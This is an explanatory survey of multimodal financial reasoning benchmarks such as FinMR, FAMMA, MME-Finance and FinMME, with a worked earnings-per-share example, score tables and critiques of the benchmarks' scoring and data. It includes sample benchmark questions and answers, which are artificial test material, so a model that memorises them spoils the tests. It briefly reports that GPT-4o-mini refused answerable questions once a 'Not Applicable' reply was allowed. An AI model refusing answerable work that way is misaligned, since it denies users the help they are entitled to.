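# Expert-level benchmarks for financial reasoning over charts, tables and text

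## What a financial question with charts and tables asks of a model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with reference answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Expert-level financial benchmarks contain questions like those that analysts, accountants and candidates for professional finance certificates have to answer. The information needed to answer them is spread across text, tables, and images such as price charts. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to test multimodal models, which take images as well as text.

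Real financial documents mix text, tables and charts. A prospectus, the legal document that describes an investment fund's risks and costs, can run from 10 to more than 600 pages, according to *When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026). A model that makes up a percentage is no use to an adviser looking up an entry fee.

### A worked question

Take an invented company, Harrow Tools. A bar chart shows its yearly revenue, with an axis in millions of dollars and no figures on the bars. The bar for 2024 reaches 560 and the bar for 2025 reaches 600. Beside the chart is a table:

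| $ million, except shares | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sales | 340 | 360 |
| Operating expenses | 116 | 120 |
| Interest | 20 | 20 |
| Income tax | 21 | 25 |
| Average ordinary shares over the year (thousands) | 48,000 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary shares at year end (thousands) | 48,000 | 56,000 |

According to a sentence below the table, Harrow paid $5 million in dividends on its preferred shares in 2025. The question is what basic earnings per share were in 2025.

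Earnings per share is the profit that belongs to each ordinary share:

earnings per share = (net income − preferred dividends) ÷ average ordinary shares

The four costs for 2025 add up to $525 million, so net income is $600 million − $525 million = $75 million. Subtracting the preferred dividends leaves $70 million. The share count of 50,000 is in thousands, so there are 50 million shares. Dividing $70 million by 50 million shares gives $1.40 per share.

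The solver first has to read the images. If a model reads the 2025 bar as 580, its revenue figure is off by about 3%, but its answer falls to $1.00, which is 29% too low. Costs take up most of the revenue, so a small error in revenue is a large error in what remains. A model that reads the neighbouring bar instead gets $0.60.

The model also has to know some finance. To calculate earnings per share, it must subtract preferred dividends before dividing, and divide by the average share count rather than the year-end count. The evidence doesn't include either rule. A model that reads every figure correctly and makes no arithmetic errors can still get $1.50 by forgetting the dividends or $1.25 by using the year-end shares.

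The model must also do the calculation and keep track of units. The costs are in millions and the shares in thousands, so a model that divides 70 by 50,000 is wrong by a factor of a thousand. The same problem occurs in real reports. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) describes a question whose answer comes from subtracting 5,134 from 110,360, where the word "millions" appears only in the table's header. The paper's model has a separate component trained just to predict the scale.

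### Reading, knowing and calculating

These three demands recur across the field under slightly different names. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) call them visual perception, knowledge reasoning and numerical computation in *FinMMR*. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) call them perception, knowledge and reasoning in *MMMU*, a benchmark of college-level questions in 30 subjects. Their annotators traced 150 wrong answers by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of that year, to their causes and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. These shares come from an old model and subjects far from finance, but they show that one accuracy figure can include different kinds of failure.

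Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FinanceMath*, gave 50 text-and-table finance problems to two experts with the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) licence and to two non-experts. Without books, the experts averaged 73% and the non-experts 58%. After correcting their answers with the help of the internet and textbooks, they reached 92% and 84%. Four people are a tiny sample, but the non-experts' 26-point gain suggests that much of what they lacked was knowledge rather than arithmetic.

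Tang and colleagues separated reading the images from solving the problem by giving each task to a different model. GPT-4o turned the images into structured text, and DeepSeek-R1, a text-based reasoning model, used that text to solve the problem. On 1,160 table questions, the pair scored 86.72%, compared with 83.53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone, the strongest single model in their main test.

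The borders are not sharp, however. Yue and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4V saw the double circles in a computer-science diagram but did not interpret them as the conventional sign for an accepting state. They counted this as missing knowledge, although it looks like a failure of vision. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* that mistakes in perception carry into every later stage. A model that misreads Harrow's revenue can therefore fail even if it does everything else correctly.

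### What a benchmark adds to the question

A benchmark item needs a reference answer, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. For the Harrow question, it is $1.40. Many items also include an explanation, the written reasoning behind the reference answer. In *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), annotators wrote the explanations as short programs. The program for Harrow would subtract 525 from 600, subtract 5 from the result, and divide by 50. FinanceMath uses Python functions with named variables, which a computer can run to check that they produce a number.

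Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer, and each benchmark sets its own rule for what counts as a match. FinMMR accepts a number only if it is within 0.2% of the reference. On the Harrow question, that would admit answers between about $1.397 and $1.403, so a model that read the bar as 599 instead of 600 would fail, and few human experts could read it more precisely by eye. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in the questions they wrote themselves by discarding images without explicit numerical data. *MME-Finance* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead puts estimated and exact calculations in separate categories. GPT-4o scored 71.88% on the exact calculations and 44.76% on the estimates, though there are only 42 estimates.

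A model can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. If it reads the revenue as 595 and forgets the preferred dividends, the two mistakes cancel out and it still gets $1.40. Chen and colleagues warn that scores on final results therefore overestimate performance, and they score the program as well. This stricter measure underestimates performance, because a question may have several valid programs and the benchmark stores only one.

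Benchmarks usually divide their questions into a training set, which developers may use to teach or adjust a model, and a test set for scoring. Chen and colleagues put 6,251 questions in the training set, 1,147 in the test set and 883 in a third set for checking models during development, and kept each report within a single set. Otherwise a training question about Harrow's net income would reveal most of the answer to a test question about its earnings per share. Contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in a model's training data, raises the same concern on a larger scale.

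### The images

Financial images include many types besides bar charts. MME-Finance has six types: candlestick charts, technical indicator charts, statistical charts, tables, documents and mixtures of these. FinMMR has 14 categories of images.

The most common non-chart image is a picture of a table, such as a scan or screenshot. All the numbers are printed, so the difficulty is finding the right cell. In a bar or line chart, the right bar or point is often easy to find, but the model may have to read its value off the axis. Professionals use these charts to compare values and follow trends, and *FinMME* (2025) reports that a panel drawn from investment banking, hedge funds and asset management relies heavily on charts for both.

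Each bar in a candlestick chart shows four prices. The thick part runs from the period's opening price to its closing price, and thin lines extend to the highest and lowest prices. Colour separates rises from falls, but red usually marks a rise on Chinese charts and a fall on American ones, so a model can identify the colour correctly and still mistake a rise for a fall. Traders often overlay technical indicators, which are curves computed from past prices or volumes, making the chart dense.

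A distribution, drawn as a histogram or a smooth curve, shows how often outcomes of each size occur. A question on risk might ask for the loss that a portfolio exceeds on only 5% of days. To answer it, the model has to judge the area under the curve and find the point on the horizontal axis that separates the worst 5% of outcomes from the rest.

Ownership and process diagrams have no axes. *CFBenchmark-MM* (2025) groups them as structural diagrams and includes charts of equity structure and a company's development path. If a diagram shows that a parent company holds 60% of a subsidiary, which holds 50% of a third firm, the parent's indirect economic share of that firm is 30%. The multiplication is easy, but the model must first follow the right lines between the boxes.

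Accuracy can differ sharply between text, table and chart questions. On French fund documents, Mouilleron and colleagues found that six open-weight models (models with published trained parameters) answered about 88–90% of the text questions correctly, 52–86% of the table questions and 34–62% of the chart questions. The chart questions were different from the table questions and fewer (128 against 488), so the gap does not isolate the effect of the image.

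### From tables as text to tables as pictures

The early benchmarks in this field did not include images. FinQA, published in 2021, has 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote from the earnings reports of large American companies. Chen and colleagues kept only pages with at most one table and dropped tables with more than 20 rows or complex nested layouts. Their system then rewrote each table row as a sentence, such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%". TAT-QA, from the same year, has 16,552 questions and pairs each table with at least two related paragraphs. Its table contents were also extracted as text.

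*MultiHiertt* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) restored some of the difficulty that FinQA had filtered out. Its documents average about four tables each, and most of the tables have nested headers. In one example, the sales table lists "Product" and "Service" rows under each of several business segments. A system that searches for "Product", "Service" and "2018" but ignores the segment headings returns 2,894 and 382, the figures for the first segment in the table, whichever segment the question concerns. The paper's own model received each cell as a sentence that included all its headers. FinanceMath, which first appeared in late 2023 and then at a conference in 2024, shifted the emphasis to financial knowledge. It has 1,200 problems built around a bank of 864 financial terms, and 40.2% of the problems include a table, still as text.

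Image benchmarks, meanwhile, contained little finance. Tang and colleagues count 1,603 financial questions among the 11,550 in MMMU. The other prominent image benchmark, *MathVista* by Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), has 6,141 visual mathematics questions from 31 datasets and does not test financial knowledge. MME-Finance and FinMMR combined financial reasoning with images. For much of FinMMR, Tang and colleagues took questions from FinanceMath and other text collections, rendered the tables as images and deleted the table text, so that a model could not answer from the text alone.

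Showing a table as an image instead of text doesn't change the finance or the arithmetic, but the model must first recognise the digits and trace the headers itself. In a sentence such as FinQA's, the number is already matched to its row and column. *InterTab* (2026) notes that images preserve structure that conversion to text often loses. Images may also be the only option. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multimodal Table Understanding* that good text versions of tables are hard to obtain in some real settings, while images are easy to get.

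Models differ in how much accuracy they lose when a table is given as an image instead of text. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave the same models 700 questions about general-interest tables twice, once with the table as web-page markup and once as an image rendered from that markup. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters fell from 50.3% to 38.9% with the image. GPT-5.2 fell from 57.4% to 54.6%, Gemini 3 Flash barely changed (65.7% to 65.4%), and one version of InternVL3.5 did slightly better. The questions are not a natural sample, because half are ones that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had mostly failed on images. Still, the stronger models lost three points or less, which makes it hard to treat the image as an obstacle in itself. In *Texts or Images?*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025) found that the better format varied with the complexity of the question and the size of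 the table. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) reports that models did better with images than with text by roughly 1–13% on average, though not on every dataset.

Where a loss does occur, it may appear more in reasoning and knowledge than in reading. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models on the same text supplied as text and as an image. With the image, one model, Ovis2.5-9B, lost only 1.0 point on perception questions but 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. So a model may read Harrow's table correctly from a picture and still be more likely to leave out the preferred dividends than if it were given the table as text.

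### Kinds of evidence

The conclusion to draw from a correct answer to the Harrow question depends on where the question came from and how researchers use it. If the question comes from a professional exam, as those in benchmarks like FinMR do, it tests whether a model knows the material on the syllabus. If an annotator writes it for a real company's chart, it tests whether the model can handle the figures that practitioners meet, and the model is less likely to have seen the question before. If the chart and table are inside a 200-page report, the model must also find them.

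Other studies examine how well benchmarks measure this skill. An audit rechecks the reference answers. If an annotator had divided by year-end shares, the benchmark would store $1.25 and mark the correct answer, $1.40, wrong. A comparison with human experts shows how hard the question is for professionals. Researchers can also change one part of the input and leave the rest alone. If they redraw the 2025 bar at 650, the answer becomes $2.40, and a model that still gives $1.40 has not used the chart. Tasks from professional work may require a spreadsheet or memo in which earnings per share is one line among many. They test whether a high benchmark score carries over to the job.

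## Questions taken from examinations and textbooks

Collecting existing questions is the cheapest way to get expert-level ones. Universities and professional bodies have written finance questions for decades, and a teacher or examiner has already chosen the answer to each. Two professional certificates supply much of the material. The CFA programme covers investment analysis and has three levels. The Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certificate covers the risks that banks and funds run, such as borrowers defaulting or markets moving against them.

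A typical question, from *FAMMA* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives a table showing the performance of the Wildcat Fund and of the market. The risk-free return was 7%, and the candidate has to calculate Sharpe's measure, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation (how widely returns vary). The options are 1.00%, 8.80%, 44.00% and 50.00%. The fund returned 18% with a standard deviation of 25%, so the answer is (18 − 7) ÷ 25 = 0.44, or 44.00%. The 8.80% option seems meant to catch candidates who confuse Sharpe's measure with Treynor's, which divides the same excess return by the fund's sensitivity to the market. If that sensitivity were 1.25, Treynor's measure would be 11 ÷ 1.25 = 8.80.

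The question names the formula and the table contains the inputs, so the candidate doesn't have to decide which measure suits the fund or where to look for its returns.

### What FinMR contains

*FinMR* is a set of 3,200 multiple-choice questions that Deng and colleagues at the University of Auckland took from past examination papers on a document-sharing site. The questions come with 3,764 images and cover 15 topics from the CFA and FRM examinations. Financial expertise is tested in 2,151 questions and financial mathematics, which sometimes includes calculus, in the other 1,049. The questions average 34 words, and their background text averages 328. Each question has an explanation of about 61 words, which annotators checked by hand.

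The images fall into seven types, including financial tables and stock price trends. The team described the benchmark in two 2025 papers, *Understanding Financial Reasoning in AI* in June and a second in October.

The number of test questions on each topic can be estimated from the June scores, because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of questions. The scores are consistent with a test set of 640 questions, a fifth of the total. About 120 of these are on market risk and 106 on credit risk, but only nine are on derivatives and nine on financial reporting, so some topic scores are much less reliable than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's best score on derivatives was 100%, or nine correct answers out of nine, and one mistake would have cut it to 89%.

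By the same arithmetic, the test set has 268 mathematical questions, or 42%, compared with 33% in the whole benchmark. An overall FinMR score therefore depends more on mathematics than the description of the full set suggests. The test set also leans towards the FRM syllabus, since market risk and credit risk alone make up more than a third of it.

### The June scores

Deng and colleagues tested multimodal models on the questions with their images. They also tested text-only models, which received image captions written by GPT-4o in place of the images. These are the scores in percent:

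| Model | Input | Overall | Mathematics | Expertise | Overall with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | images | 75.94 | 73.13 | 77.96 | 80.78 |
| GPT-4o | images | 72.19 | 71.43 | 73.17 | 81.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | images | 70.83 | 70.26 | 71.24 | 82.06 |
| Qwen-VL | images | 52.66 | 43.66 | 59.14 | 65.00 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | images | 19.38 | 13.81 | 23.39 | 27.19 |
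| LLaVA-NeXT | images | 16.72 | 14.18 | 18.15 | 28.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | captions | 61.25 | 66.42 | 57.53 | 71.88 |
| Qwen | captions | 55.62 | 52.99 | 57.53 | 67.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | captions | 53.91 | 42.91 | 61.83 | 64.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | captions | 47.81 | 34.70 | 57.26 | 61.37 |
| GPT-o1 | captions | 46.56 | 33.96 | 55.65 | 60.31 |
| Llama 3.2 | captions | 27.34 | 23.51 | 30.11 | 36.09 |

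Two models scored below 20%, less than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. These models sometimes repeated the same line until they reached the length limit, and a response without a recognisable option letter counted as wrong. Their scores therefore reflect unfinished answers as well as a lack of knowledge.

In Deng and colleagues' comparison, Claude and Gemini scored 22 and 23 points higher when they saw the images instead of captions. Llama scored eight points lower, and the Qwen model that read captions scored three points higher than the Qwen model that saw images. Their conclusion that multimodal models beat text models therefore holds only for the two strong closed models in the table. GPT-4o wrote all the captions, so some of Claude's and Gemini's gain may only reflect what it left out.

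They also conclude that mathematics is consistently harder than expertise, by about ten points. Most rows in the table fit this, but DeepSeek-R1 is the clear exception, scoring nine points higher on mathematics. It was one of only two models in the table trained specifically to reason at length before answering, and the other, GPT-o1, scored lower on mathematics than on expertise. Two models are too few to say whether that kind of training matters here.

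The last column shows the effect of a method the team calls error feedback learning. A model first answers questions outside the test set, and the team stores its wrong answers in a database with written feedback on what went wrong. For each test question, the system then adds the most similar stored question and its feedback to the prompt. Every score rose by 5 to 14 points, with no retraining.

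This works for the same reason that revising from past papers helps a student. Examiners reuse formats, and a worked solution to a very similar question shows which formula to use. The gain may therefore come as much from examinations repeating themselves as from learning about mistakes. An experiment that retrieved correct solutions without the mistakes would help to separate the two effects.

### Two tables that do not agree

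The scores in the October paper are hard to reconcile with these. GPT-4o, given the images, scored 72.19% in June and 50.00% in October. The June runs used a setting that lets answers vary from one run to the next, but on 640 questions such variation should move a score by a couple of points, not 22.

The two other discrepancies affect whole rows. The June row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with captions reappears almost unchanged in October as the row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, with images. If the October row is correct, the newer Claude scores 22 points below the older one on the same kind of input. The June row for Llama 3.2 with captions likewise reappears as the row for Llama 4 Maverick.

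Two models can tie on an overall score by chance, but they are very unlikely to match across a row. A mix-up of rows or labels would explain the match. We can't tell from the numbers alone where the mix-up happened, or whether GPT-4o's lower score has the same cause.

Much of FinMR is unaffected by this. Both papers and the abstract listed for the ICLR 2025 conference give the same question counts, and the questions and explanations don't depend on any model's score. The June table is also mostly consistent internally. The mathematical and expertise scores combine exactly into the overall score for Claude, GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-4o they combine to 72.44% instead of 72.19%.

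The two papers can't support a comparison over time. Their results aren't reliable evidence that GPT-4o got worse or that Claude's next version was a step back, although a side-by-side reading would suggest both. The October scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick shouldn't be included in any ranking until someone reruns the tests.

In the October paper, GPT-4o correctly answered 67.9% of the questions with tables but only 41% of those with diagrams. These figures come from the run with the lower overall score, so their exact values are uncertain. The higher accuracy on tables is easier to believe, because Mouilleron and colleagues found the same gap between tables and charts when they tested entirely different models on French fund documents.

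### FAMMA

FAMMA draws more on university material than on professional exams. Seven volunteer researchers with backgrounds in science and engineering, two of them with finance degrees, searched open textbooks, exams and other study materials. They kept questions at least as hard as CFA Level 1 that came with tables, charts or other images. They also rewrote some questions and wrote new ones. The main part, FAMMA-Basic, has 1,945 questions, although the counts by language add up to 1,975. About 70% are in English, and the rest are in Chinese or French.

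The questions cover eight subfields. Portfolio management is the largest, with 602 questions, and economics the smallest, with 44. Risk management isn't one of them, and Deng and colleagues give this as one reason for building FinMR. Just over half of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a free-text answer, which GPT-4o grades.

Xue and colleagues report that GPT-o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024, answered 88% of FAMMA-Basic correctly and that DeepSeek-R1 answered 80%. DeepSeek-R1 worked from text that ordinary character-recognition software had extracted from the images. Since it still reached 80%, most of the images in FAMMA-Basic must be material to read, such as tables and formulas, rather than pictures whose shape matters.

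Scores were much lower on FAMMA-LivePro, a second set of 103 questions that four finance practitioners wrote from scratch and whose answers are not public. GPT-o1 scored 60% and DeepSeek-R1 55% according to the paper's text, but 51.4% and 46.6% according to its table. The drop is at least 25 points with either set of figures. The new questions may be harder, so the drop alone does not prove that the models had memorised the old ones.

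On LivePro, GPT-o1 answered 95.4% of the easy questions that needed no arithmetic, but only 25.0% of the easy ones that did and none of the hard ones that did. When Xue and colleagues had the model write a short Python program for each calculation and ran the program, its accuracy on arithmetic questions rose to 83.3% on the easy ones, 92.8% on the medium ones and 62.5% on the hard ones, and its overall score rose to 78.6%. The model could evidently set up most of these problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

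GPT-o1 correctly answered only 38.8% of the hard questions without arithmetic. Xue and colleagues attributed about 75% of each model's errors on non-arithmetic questions to gaps in financial knowledge. They then gave GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 passages retrieved from five CFA Level III study books, but the scores barely changed. Their explanation is that the models had already learned most textbook material.

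These two findings are hard to reconcile. If the models have the textbook knowledge, a "knowledge gap" must mean something else, such as not recognising which idea applies. The retrieval system may also have picked the wrong passages, since it used a small search model and returned only five per question.

In one example, a table shows many buy orders and few sell orders for a share, and the question is whether a specialist, a dealer who keeps a stock of the shares, should hold more or fewer of them. GPT-o1 advised selling while demand was strong. The reference answer is to hold more, because the price is likely to rise. That is sensible as a textbook answer, but a dealer who already held too many shares would have good reason to sell.

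GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 70% on portfolio management in FAMMA-Basic and below 5% in LivePro, and Xue and colleagues call such tasks virtually unsolved. But LivePro has only 18 portfolio questions, so a score below 5% means the model got none right. The practitioners wrote the questions in English and then translated them into Chinese and French, so the 18 questions are probably six problems in three languages. Failing six problems, which may share a template, is weak evidence about a whole subfield.

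LivePro is better than FAMMA-Basic for comparing languages because it translates the same questions into each language. In FAMMA-Basic, four of the five models that Xue and colleagues compared scored lowest in Chinese, but the Chinese questions are different from the English ones and may be harder. In LivePro, Chinese was still the weakest language for three of the five. LivePro has only 34 questions per language, so one answer changes a model's score by about three percentage points.

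### The same sources in MMMU and XFinBench

MMMU also draws on college exams, quizzes and textbooks. Xue and colleagues object that it covers finance only thinly because it covers so many subjects. It has about 1,600 finance questions, not far short of FAMMA-Basic's total, so the objection is stronger on depth than on quantity. There is little reason for a general undergraduate benchmark to include the option pricing or bond mathematics of a master's course.

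*XFinBench* (2025) uses 4,235 examples from graduate finance textbooks to test 18 models on five capabilities and compare them with human experts. Its developers chose textbooks partly because they make it easy to record which knowledge each problem requires. A problem at the end of a chapter on hedging almost certainly tests hedging. When an analyst writes a question about a real company, annotators have to identify the required knowledge afterwards, and they may disagree.

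### Knowledge or perception

Deng and colleagues claim that FinMR tests knowledge, while other financial image benchmarks, including FinMME, mostly test perception. *FinMTM* (2026), a later benchmark of conversations about financial images, similarly describes early benchmarks as dealing with chart reading and FinMR as moving the focus to knowledge-intensive reasoning.

Neither *FinMME* nor *FinMMR* is clearly a perception test. *FinMME* has more than 11,000 samples from financial research across 18 financial domains, although a question about a research chart often needs nothing beyond the chart. *FinMMR* is hard to describe as a perception test, because it draws heavily on the knowledge problems of FinanceMath and Tang and colleagues present it as a test of reasoning in 14 financial subdomains. Neither benchmark is a direct reply to Deng and colleagues.

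FinMR's own error analysis is a bigger problem for the claim that the benchmark tests knowledge more than perception. Deng and colleagues attribute 72.84% of the models' errors to failures of image recognition, and far fewer to misunderstood questions or wrong formulas.

One of their examples suggests that the categories are to blame, at least in part. GPT-4o had to find a five-year spot rate, the yearly rate of interest on a single payment five years away. It took 4.0% from a graph. The correct solution is a calculation:

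(1.0437 ÷ 0.8394)^(1/5) − 1 = 4.453%

The figures appear to come from the standard method for deriving spot rates from a bond that pays interest every year. Suppose a five-year bond with a price of 1 pays 4.37% a year. The solver subtracts the present value of the first four interest payments from the price, which leaves 0.8394 as the present value of the last payment of 1.0437. The spot rate is the yearly growth rate that turns 0.8394 into 1.0437 over five years. Deng and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer as an image recognition error because the model did not extract the data it needed from the image. But someone who had never learned the method would not know which data to extract.

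FAMMA's error analysis found the opposite, attributing about three quarters of the mistakes to gaps in knowledge. The two results are compatible. Xue and colleagues looked only at LivePro questions without arithmetic, and their models included GPT-o1. FinMR's examples of image failures come mostly from LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, which were much weaker at reading images. The proportion of perception errors depends as much on the model as on the questions, so it can't establish what each benchmark tests. DeepSeek-R1's result on FinMR is more informative, because it answered 61.25% of the questions correctly using only captions of the images.

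### The case for examination questions

The survey *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) gives the usual argument for using exam and textbook questions. Degree and certification questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, they already mix text, calculations, graphs and tables, and their scores are easy to interpret. If a model does well on fixed income and badly on derivatives, a reader who knows the syllabus can tell what it is missing. This requires enough questions on each topic. FinMR's nine test questions on derivatives are too few, but FAMMA-Basic's 296 are enough.

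Collecting existing questions also takes less expert time than writing new ones. FAMMA's volunteers assembled almost 2,000 questions, 99.5% of them with explanations. Four practitioners, each with five to ten years of experience, wrote LivePro's 103 questions, or about 34 before translation. Writing hundreds of new questions in each subfield would take far more of such practitioners' time.

The syllabus also provides an external standard of difficulty. FAMMA's annotators assigned its three difficulty levels by reference to the CFA curriculum, and two of them, working separately, agreed on roughly 80% of the questions. But the levels only partly follow the curriculum, because a question also moved up a level if it came with several tables or images. One question asks which of two firms has more current assets, which only requires comparing $92,616 with $70,101. The paper's illustration labels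 it medium, and the data file labels a near-identical version hard.

A standard built for people may not suit models. The easy arithmetic questions in LivePro were simple for a trained human with a calculator, but GPT-o1 got three quarters of them wrong until it could run code.

Examination questions remain in use in 2026. One task in CLEF's *FinMMEval*, a shared evaluation open to research teams, consists of multilingual questions in the style of the CFA, accountancy and similar examinations, scored only on accuracy. Separate tasks cover analysis across different sources of information.

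### The case against

The main objection to these questions is that the examiner has already done a large part of the analyst's job. *FinMMDocR* (2025) contrasts abstract, exam-style questions with the work of analysts, who have to form assumptions from the situation and then find the figures in dense documents. An examiner might specify a discount rate of 8%, for example, which an analyst would have to choose and defend. That choice often affects the valuation more than any later step.

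*FinDocMRE* (2026) makes a related complaint that FinMR and several other sets supply isolated images, already picked out for the question. In the Harrow Tools example, the candidate would get the chart and the cost table on the same page, but in practice they might be 80 pages apart, with an earlier, since-corrected version of the table in between. *FinMTM* objects that the questions are single-turn, so a model never has to handle a follow-up or stay consistent with its earlier answers.

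Settled answers also have a cost. One of the mistakes that Deng and colleagues discuss concerns distance to default, which measures how far a company's assets are above the level at which it could no longer pay its debts. The reference solution is

distance to default = (asset value − default point) ÷ asset volatility

LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL used a different formula, based on the logarithm of assets over debt and the expected growth of the assets. Deng and colleagues count this formula as wrong, but both versions appear in finance textbooks, and they give different numbers. For a company with assets of 100, a default point of 80 and a volatility of 10, the first formula gives 2.0, while the second, with growth of 3% over one year, gives about 2.5. A multiple-choice question can accept only one of these, and the right one depends on which chapter the question came from. A candidate who has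 studied the syllabus knows that, but a model has to infer it from the wording, so the question partly tests familiarity with an examination's conventions.

The material is also old. The companies in textbook questions have balance sheets from 2015 or earlier, and a model can analyse them without knowing about current interest rates, accounting rules or markets. This keeps the reference answers stable, but it also means that many of the questions have been on the public web for years, where companies that train models could collect them.

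Copyright limits what material benchmark builders can use. Xue and colleagues argue that FAMMA counts as fair use under American law because they rewrote the questions, the research is non-commercial, and no single source provides more than 5% of the data. Their main sources include MIT OpenCourseWare, which allows redistribution, and papers on Academia.edu, which doesn't allow it as freely. FinMR's questions come from a site where users upload documents, so a question's origin is only as certain as the upload. Both benchmarks contain the questions that were available, which aren't necessarily the ones professional bodies would choose to test candidates.

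A pass also means something different for a model than for a person. Employers value the CFA certificate partly because someone who can answer the questions has usually spent hundreds of hours studying and can also read a messy report, ask for a missing figure and notice when an answer looks absurd. The examination doesn't have to test these abilities, because people who pass it tend to have them. A model that answers the same questions may lack them, and a high score on FinMR or FAMMA is not evidence that it has them.

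## New questions written for real charts, tables and trading screens

Other researchers wrote new questions about the images that analysts and investors look at in trading software, research reports and company accounts. These images have overlapping lines and small print, and the one relevant figure may be among dozens of others.

### Trading screens and phone photographs

Investors often want to know about what is on their screen, and MME-Finance imitates that situation. Gan and colleagues took screenshots of financial pages on a computer, photographed the same areas of the screen with a phone, and captured the same content in phone apps. Computer screenshots make up 47.3% of the English set and phone photographs 40.5%. The 2024 version has 1,171 questions in English and 1,103 in Chinese. GPT-4o drafted the questions and people corrected them.

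The answers are free text, and a model judge gives each one a mark from 0 to 5. A score of 60% is an average mark of 3, not the share of questions answered correctly. In the English set, 734 questions test perception, such as reading a number or finding a line. Another 175 need a calculation, and 240 need financial knowledge or judgement, including 53 that call for investment advice. The remaining 22 have no answer.

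One of the hard perception questions uses a price chart with several moving averages. Each is a line showing the average price over a number of previous days, such as 5, 20 or 60. The question is which line is highest on the first day shown. The solver has to match each line to its label and follow it to the edge of the chart, where the lines run close together. The answer is the 20-day line, but GPT-4o chose the 60-day line and Qwen2-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, chose the 5-day line. On the 229 questions about position, the best of the 19 models scored 30.31%.

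Qwen2-VL-72B had the highest overall score, 65.69%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.18%. GPT-4o scored 58.32% on candlestick charts and 55.68% on technical indicator charts, compared with 67.84% on statistical charts and 68.55% on tables. Gan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the specialised knowledge that trading charts require. The moving-average question suggests another cause, because it requires almost no financial knowledge but very precise reading of the chart. The mix of tasks may also differ between image types.

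Phone photographs were harder than computer screenshots. GPT-4o scored 58.31% on the photographs and 65.67% on the screenshots. One question, asked about both kinds of image, was how much a company's cash flow rose between two quarters. From the screenshot, a model correctly calculated 15.35B − 7.33B = 8.02B (B for billion). From the photograph, the same model misread the decimal points as commas and each B as an 8, and calculated 15,358 − 7,338 = 8,020. The two false eights happened to cancel out, so the answer would be correct in millions, but the model gave no unit.

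The unanswerable questions test whether a model replies that the image doesn't contain the answer. Their prompt allows the reply "Not Applicable", and GPT-4o-mini got all 22 right. When Gan and colleagues allowed that reply on every question, GPT-4o-mini's overall score fell from 57.34% to 41.32%, largely because it began to refuse questions that had answers. GPT-4o lost less than two points. A perfect score on the unanswerable questions can therefore come from a model that refuses too readily.

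MME-Finance has since grown to 4,751 items, including 2,000 two-option questions and 477 multi-turn questions, according to the abstract of the version published at the 2025 ACM Multimedia conference, as reproduced by Paper Digest (2026). Gan and colleagues' project page still lists the 2024 scores, so it doesn't show how newer models would do.

### Charts from research reports

*FinMME* has many more questions, and they are easier to mark. Its developers gathered more than 7,000 research reports and web-page screenshots, took 4,458 images from them, and had 20 annotators prepare 11,099 questions. About two thirds of the questions concern research on companies and their shares. More than half (6,466) test fine-grained perception (extracting a number or noticing a local change in a chart).

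The questions come in three formats: multiple choice with one right option, multiple choice with several, and calculations that allow a margin of error. These are some of the scores that *FinMME* reports, in percent:

| Model | One right option | Several right options | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.06 | 54.26 | 36.60 | 52.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.73 | 54.11 | 35.59 | 51.85 |
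| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.61 | 47.59 | 37.35 | 48.20 |
| GPT-4o | 58.49 | 45.74 | 35.06 | 46.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.29 | 31.98 | 30.15 | 39.87 |

The last model has only 3 billion parameters and still beat GPT-4o on questions with one right option, but it fell 14 points behind when several options could be right. Questions that ask for one of a few options about a single chart evidently do little to separate strong models from weak ones. The scores in the second column also include a penalty for wrong selections, so they partly measure caution.

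The last column is the simple average of six category scores, three for the formats shown here and three for skill levels. Calculations therefore count as much as any other category, however few there are. If the three skill levels were weighted by their number of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B would score about 56%.

Scores also varied by subject. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 64.80% on consumer companies and 38.62% on fixed income (bonds). The published percentages are consistent with 145 fixed-income questions, a sample large enough to make the 26-point gap convincing but too small to rank models a few points apart.

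### Calculations from real figures

A model can do well on both benchmarks described so far by reading alone. Every question in FinMMR, which Tang and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, requires a calculation and an exact numerical answer. It has 4,300 questions and 8,700 images.

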